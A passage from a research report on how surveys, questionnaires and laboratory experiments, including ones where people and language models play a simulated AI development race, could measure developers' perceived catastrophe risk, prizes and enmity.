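None of the surveys reports an estimate of any actor's chance of winning or asks what winning would be worth in dollars. Apart from the national security survey's question about leadership, the closest question to one about enmity is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them over the next five years. Centralization of power came second, with 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks. But an expert may pick it out of fear of China, OpenAI or their own government, whereas enmity in a race model is always toward a particular rival.

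### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions. The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The second asked only about cases in which people fail to control AI, and the third only about the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% for the first and third questions but 10% for the second, even though failures of control are only some of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. The groups were large and random, so the wording probably caused the difference, although no individual respondent gave contradictory answers.

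A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. Respondents who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others were given examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts doubts that asking for percentages undermines its own survey. It argues that someone who meant a tiny number but felt obliged to give a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many answers well above 5% are hard to explain as misplaced decimals. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, whereas more thought should lower the figures if the format had inflated them. These are good arguments about AI researchers, but nobody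 seems to have tested the 1-in-X format on researchers or officials.

Despite the discrepancy, a modeler can use a rough answer to explain spending, but not to predict precautions. In the earlier contest with three actors who each spend $100 billion, a perceived risk of 5% implies a prize of $474 billion at *r* = 1, and a risk of 1 in 15 million implies $450 billion. These figures are close because either risk reduces the expected value of the prize by at most 5%. The discrepancy matters much more for the developer with expected winnings of $200 billion that could remove a tenth of the risk by moving computing power to safety. That reduction is worth $1 billion to the developer if it perceives a risk of 5%, but only about $1,300 if it perceives a risk of 1 in 15 million.

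Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected this after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar mistake in its summary, writing that 33% of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years, when 33% was the median probability respondents gave.

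### Who answers, and how freely

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat. If many skeptics did the same, the results overstate concern. For example, if 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk, and people with this view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among researchers would be 18%.

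AI Impacts thinks the bias is much smaller, for several reasons. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious motive to promote the subject, also gave a median of 5%. Women were less likely to respond and gave less extreme answers, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond and were more worried than average.

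O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people and paid them nothing. They report a response rate of 7.6%, the share who started the survey, but the answers they analyzed came from 4.3% of those invited.

Different groups can give very different answers to an identically worded question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, but in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Some of the gap may be due to opinion changing between the polls. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already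 worried are more likely to look into them.

Company staff have further reasons to hold back. Many of the first signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter withheld their names. People also adjust what they say to their audience when no employer is watching. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities for the early arrival of transformative AI to people a high figure might put off, and had also felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a survey of fellow researchers.

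A promise of confidentiality helps only if employees believe it. Randomized response, a survey method, protects them even if the answers leak. Each employee tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose employees are asked whether they see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 65% say yes. About 50% said so because of the coin. The other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of staff hold that view. A manager who saw an employee's "yes" would not know whether the coin had produced it. The method needs a large sample, so it could work for a company's staff but not for its five top executives.

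### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some critics think no survey design can make extinction probabilities useful to governments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a forecast. Insurers can count past car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and nothing similar has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but there is no such theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and forecasters disagree enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

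A good record on other questions doesn't help much. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Detecting the difference with a standard scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, most of whom saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, which is a reason to trust them about benchmarks but hardly tests their view of that risk.

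A race model needs data on what actors believe, including inaccurate forecasts, because they act on those beliefs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give this as a reason for surveying officials, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from real clashes of interest. An analyst predicting American spending in the 1950s, for example, would have needed officials' estimate of Soviet missiles, even though it was wrong. AI as Normal Technology is compatible with this use, since it objects only to basing public policy on the forecasts and accepts that they may help companies make decisions.

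The reply is correct, but it only justifies surveying the people who make decisions, not surveying academics in their place. It does not help a regulator decide how strict a safety rule should be, because that depends on the true risk. It also holds only if actors have a belief to report. If an official would answer 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, both numbers may have little to do with what the official does. Researchers can test this by checking whether people's answers predict their choices.

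To measure how firmly experts hold their beliefs, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking them not only for a probability of catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Two experts who both put the probability at 25% might have the numbers (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). The second expert has almost no evidence either way, so a serious AI accident would probably change their estimate much more than that of the first, who reports no ignorance. A model that predicts how actors respond to news therefore needs these numbers as well as the probability.

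### Four questions for a developer

A short questionnaire could measure the four beliefs and values that outsiders cannot observe. The version below is for the leaders of a company with one serious rival, "Rival A". If there were more rivals, the leaders would answer again for each. "First" means first to operate an AI that can do all the work of the company's research staff, and "catastrophe" means that the AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers shown are invented.

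| Parameter | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability | What is the chance that your company will be first, whether or not a catastrophe follows? | 60% |
| Perceived catastrophe risk | If your company is first at its present pace, what is the chance of a catastrophe? What if Rival A is first? | 10%; 15% |
| Prize | If there were certain to be no catastrophe, what is the most your company would pay to be first instead of second? | $400 billion |
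| Enmity | Suppose Rival A is certain to be first and its AI is certain to be safe. Your company could be first instead, but with some chance of a catastrophe. What is the highest chance at which it would do so? | 20% |

The first question includes wins that end in catastrophe because, as with the prediction market, leaving them out would understate a careless developer's chances of winning. The last question revises the national security survey's question to name the rival, specify that the alternative is safe, and ask what the company would do rather than what society should accept. For the catastrophe question, the interviewer could ask half of the leaders for a percentage and the other half for odds of "1 in X", and add Lohn's two questions about evidence.

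An interviewer can check the answers against each other. Enmity is the prize divided by the distance between a safe win and a catastrophe, so a prize of $400 billion and an enmity of 0.2 imply a distance of $2 trillion. With more than 800 million deaths, that is less than $2,500 per death. Either the company counts only its own losses, or its leaders have not thought carefully about the fourth question. If they valued each life at $1 million, they would accept a risk of no more than about 0.05% to beat a safe rival. The interviewer should point this out and let them revise their answers.

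If respondents keep their answers, those answers predict what the company would do if it could delay its system. Delaying would lower its own risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6% and its chance of being first from 60% to 55%. With a catastrophe counted as zero, the company values its own safe win at $2,000 billion and a safe win by Rival A at $1,600 billion.

1. Without the delay, the company wins safely in 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of cases and Rival A does in 0.40 × 0.85 = 34%. The expected value is $1,080 billion + $544 billion = $1,624 billion.
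2. With the delay, the figures are 0.55 × 0.94 = 51.7% and 0.45 × 0.85 = 38.25%. The expected value is $1,034 billion + $612 billion = $1,646 billion.

The company should therefore accept the delay. It would refuse if its enmity were above about 0.46, or if it put its own risk at 1% and expected the delay to remove the same two-fifths of that risk. The wording of the second question could therefore change the prediction.

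If a company gave these answers and then turned down such a delay, its leaders may have misled the interviewer, or someone else may have made the decision. Interviewing the chief executive, the head of research and the board members separately would help show which happened.

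## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

In a laboratory experiment, people play a race for money, whereas a questionnaire records what they say they would do. If players respond to risk as a model assumes, an analyst who sees only their choices should be able to estimate how much risk they faced. Because the experimenter sets the prize and the risk, that estimate can be checked against the true value, which isn't possible in a real race.

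### A race for two pounds

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment based on Han and colleagues' game. They recruited people through the online platform Prolific and matched them in pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between moves labeled SAFE and UNSAFE.

- A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5.
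- Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. An unsafe move therefore always paid 1.4 units more.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
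- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the winner's share of unsafe moves. Losers faced no such risk.

A winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, that chance was 20% for a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds.

Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, which measured their appetite for risk. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

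### How players responded to risk

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected the gambles to predict who would play unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%, too close for an analyst to tell the two groups apart from these rates alone. Given how much players varied, a true fall of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely.

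The payoffs may partly explain this. Suppose two players have always played safe and the race lasts nine rounds. If both continue to play safe, each expects 59 units. If one plays unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the unsafe player wins the whole prize and earns about 110 units, barring a setback. The risk of a setback is 6.7% in one group and 10% in the other, so the expected payoff is about 103 or 99 units, far more than 59. The higher maximum therefore barely reduces the incentive to get half a step ahead.

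Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after noticing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose the unsafe move 64.0% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, though one of the paper's captions reverses its direction. The groups played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025 and also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the gap is no longer significant.

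### Rivals and position

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. These analyses are exploratory, so the patterns need to be confirmed in new data.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals' moves. In the simplest regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds that a player would play unsafe by 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to play unsafe later, though the evidence for this is weaker.

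The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests an equally clear effect of position, but that effect depends on what happened in the previous round. After both players had played safe, each step of lead changed the log-odds of an unsafe move by −0.296 (*p* = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). An interaction of +0.466 (*p* = 0.011) reverses the effect after a player's own unsafe move. The table combines the coefficients from the version with the control, for a player who would play unsafe half the time if level:

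| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log-odds | Unsafe play when one step behind | Unsafe play when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.078 | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 | 46% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 45% | 55% |

Falling behind is associated with more unsafe play only in the first two rows, and very weakly in the second. One reason for the reversal may be that players get ahead by playing unsafe, so the leaders include many who habitually play that way.

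Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the first row to fear of falling behind, but under the rules a player who feels no fear has the same incentive. In a nine-round race, an unsafe move gains 1.4 units for a player who is certain to lose or certain to win. The player certain to lose risks nothing by making it. For the player certain to win, when the maximum risk is 60%, each unsafe move adds 6.7 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 units, an expected loss of about 7 units.

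The estimated effect of a rival's last move also depends on the regression. It is smaller and just misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. A pair that keeps retaliating would have a high baseline, so this method may understate the effect. Neither regression can prove that one player's unsafe move caused the other's, because a player's last move depends on everything that came before it.

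### A model of players who barely respond to payoffs

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one begins safe and the other unsafe. Players sometimes compare payoffs and switch. The probability that a player using strategy B adopts strategy A is

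1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*f*_A − *f*_B))),

where *f* is a strategy's average payoff and *β* is the strength of selection. Players also pick a strategy at random with probability *μ*.

At *β* = 2, a player almost always copies a strategy that earns a few units more. The model then predicts nearly universal unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. Real players did not follow this pattern, and the model fits their behavior best with *β* = 0.01 and *μ* = 0.05. At this *β*, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 units more, half the prize, only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

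With selection this weak, the model reproduces the modest difference between the 10% group and the others, but this gives the model only limited support. Players who ignored payoffs and spread evenly over the four strategies would play unsafe half the time, which is close to the observed 56% to 64%.

Fernández Domingos and Han could estimate *β* because they had set the payoffs in the experiment themselves. Only the product of *β* and the payoffs matters in the formula, so *β* = 0.01 with a prize of 100 units predicts the same behavior as *β* = 2 with every payoff 200 times smaller. An analyst who knew neither *β* nor the payoffs of real developers could not tell whether a company was responding weakly to a huge prize or strongly to a small one.

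### Earlier patent races

Economists tested race theory in the laboratory long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play a patent race that Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled in 1987. Players invested in stages, and progress was uncertain. In the theory, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race approaches a monopoly as the gap between them widens.

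In Zizzo's experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted, but players in general invested more as they progressed, which the theory did not explain. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

Later experiments have matched equilibrium predictions more closely. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, assigned players to start level, ahead or behind. Tied players invested most, then leaders, then followers, as the paper's model predicted. Play also moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, once players had some practice. Fernández Domingos and Han's players had only one race, which may be one reason their choices look so noisy, and real developers will not get much practice at racing to AGI either.

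Followers in Kassab and Xie's races reduced their effort, whereas some followers in the AI race took more risks. The cost of catching up may explain the difference. In a patent race, a follower has to pay for extra effort that will probably be wasted. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, moving faster earns money immediately. A real developer that falls behind faces a mix of these incentives, because skipping tests saves money but buying more chips is expensive. The experiments therefore don't establish a general rule about how followers behave.

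The experiments agree better on how weakly players respond to the rules. Kassab and Xie describe a 2010 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and colleagues in which players responded less to the parameters of a patent race than equilibrium theory predicts. A model that allowed for mistakes fitted their behavior better, just as a noisy model fits the AI race players.

### Language models in the same race

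In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each contributed 60 records of play, one for each side of 30 races. The prompt before every move included the round number, the maximum risk, the state of the race and the previous moves. The standard prompt did not describe the company's executive.

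In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Five of the models also have published results for each level of risk:

| Player | Unsafe play at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% | Change from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 points |
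| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 points |
| People, from round 2 | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 points |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and GPT-5-nano hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, playing unsafe on almost every move when the risk was low and on almost none when it was high.

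GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but similar averages can come from very different play. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common sequences of moves and positions. The human records covered all eleven, every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none. Copies of one model therefore cannot substitute for a varied group of people.

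Pham and colleagues varied the language models' prompt by describing the company's executive in one of six ways, from cautious to risk-seeking. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's choices among the six gambles, by contrast, had almost no correlation with how they played (*r* = −0.015). A researcher who used language models to simulate developers could therefore get very different rates of unsafe play by changing how the prompt describes the developers.

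It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. This result is weak evidence about the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are far more capable.

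In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). When it was given a risk-seeking description, the pattern reversed, with unsafe play at 50% when it was last and 63% when it led. Pham and colleagues suspect that the model was in the lead because it had already played unsafe, which could also explain the reversal among human players.

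### From paid volunteers to developers

The experiment differs from a race to AGI in who bears the risk, because a catastrophe would also hurt the losers.

In one climate experiment on shared risk, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. If they fail, they all face a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing the money they have left. Most groups failed, and even at 90% only about half succeeded. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* reports that people in such experiments generally contribute more when a loss is more likely. This suggests that the level of a shared risk can influence people's behavior, although the climate game, unlike an AI race, offers no prize for being first.

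Sharing the setback between the players would not be enough to make the AI race realistic. Suppose each unsafe move by either player added 6.7 percentage points to the risk that both would lose their earnings. A player certain to lose the race might have only 10 units at stake. An unsafe move would then reduce that player's expected earnings by 0.7 units through the added risk but earn 1.4, so the player would keep playing unsafe. The players would need something valuable to lose besides their winnings, like the €40 in the climate game.

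The stakes were also tiny. Winning was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2 for about 20 minutes. Larger sums might not make players reason much better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested students in Nairobi on well-known reasoning errors and raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students spent 40% longer on their answers but improved very little or not at all. However, those tasks had right answers, while choices in the race also depend on how much risk a player is willing to take, and someone who would gamble with £2 might be much more careful with a company.

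It is also unclear whether ordinary people respond as executives would. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people, and found a significant difference in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad result but found that most of the experiments had not measurably changed anyone's answers, which left little room for the groups to differ. Among the 30 effects that were significant for elites, 19 differed from those for the public. The elites in these experiments were politicians, civil servants and military officers rather than heads of technology companies.

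### When parameters do not settle the choice

The findings are evidence against the assumption that fixed parameters alone determine an actor's choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity, the weight of capability and what each team knows determine each team's precautions. In the experiment, players with identical prizes and risks behaved differently, and their choices varied with the opening move and the rival's last move. Changing the risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

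Race theory can accommodate part of this. Han and colleagues' game includes a strategy of copying the rival. The parameters may determine which strategy a player adopts, while the history of the race determines what the player does next. Two races with the same parameters could then turn out differently because one began with an unsafe move. The weak response to risk is harder to accommodate, because in most race models risk is one of the main reasons for restraint.

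Someone estimating perceived risk could mistake a reaction to a rival for a change in what the developer believes. Suppose a developer shortens its safety tests a month after a rival does. Under a model that leaves out past moves, this would imply that the developer now sees less danger or a larger prize, even if neither had changed. It would be better to compare the developer's choices after similar moves by its rivals.

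### A race with developers as players

For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about AI crises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from three facilitators' recollections of 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams represent states and technology companies. Players could propose almost any action, and the game's main purpose was to teach them about AI risk. Such games can suggest strategies that a simple experiment would miss, but they cannot measure how much a given change in risk affects behavior.

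Testing how the level of risk affects developers' play would require a fair number of developers. In Fernández Domingos and Han's data, players' rates of unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 90 players in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. No company has 180 people who decide how fast to develop AI. A study would need fewer people if each played several races at different levels of risk, in random order.

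The experimenter should also randomly assign some players to start ahead and others behind, as Kassab and Xie did, so that position doesn't depend on a player's habits. Some rivals could be computer programs that make unsafe moves at random times, as long as the players know they may face one. A player's response would then be evidence of how a rival's unsafe move affects behavior. Varying the prize and the risk separately, and sometimes making the risk shared, would show which of these changes affects behavior. Between rounds, players could state their chance of winning and what they expect the rival to do, so the analyst wouldn't have to guess their beliefs from their moves.

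Developers would know why researchers were watching them play, and few would want to be seen pressing a button marked UNSAFE. Neutral labels and confidential results would help, though most players would probably still guess what the experiment was about. Developers' companies also make such decisions in groups, so a team of executives with different responsibilities might represent a company better than any one of them.

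Even then, the results would be useful only if play in the game matched decisions at work. Researchers could test this by recording each team's choices and then tracking what its company did when a rival released a stronger model. If the teams that responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own came from companies that shortened their testing after a rival's release, the game would be measuring behavior that also occurs in the race.
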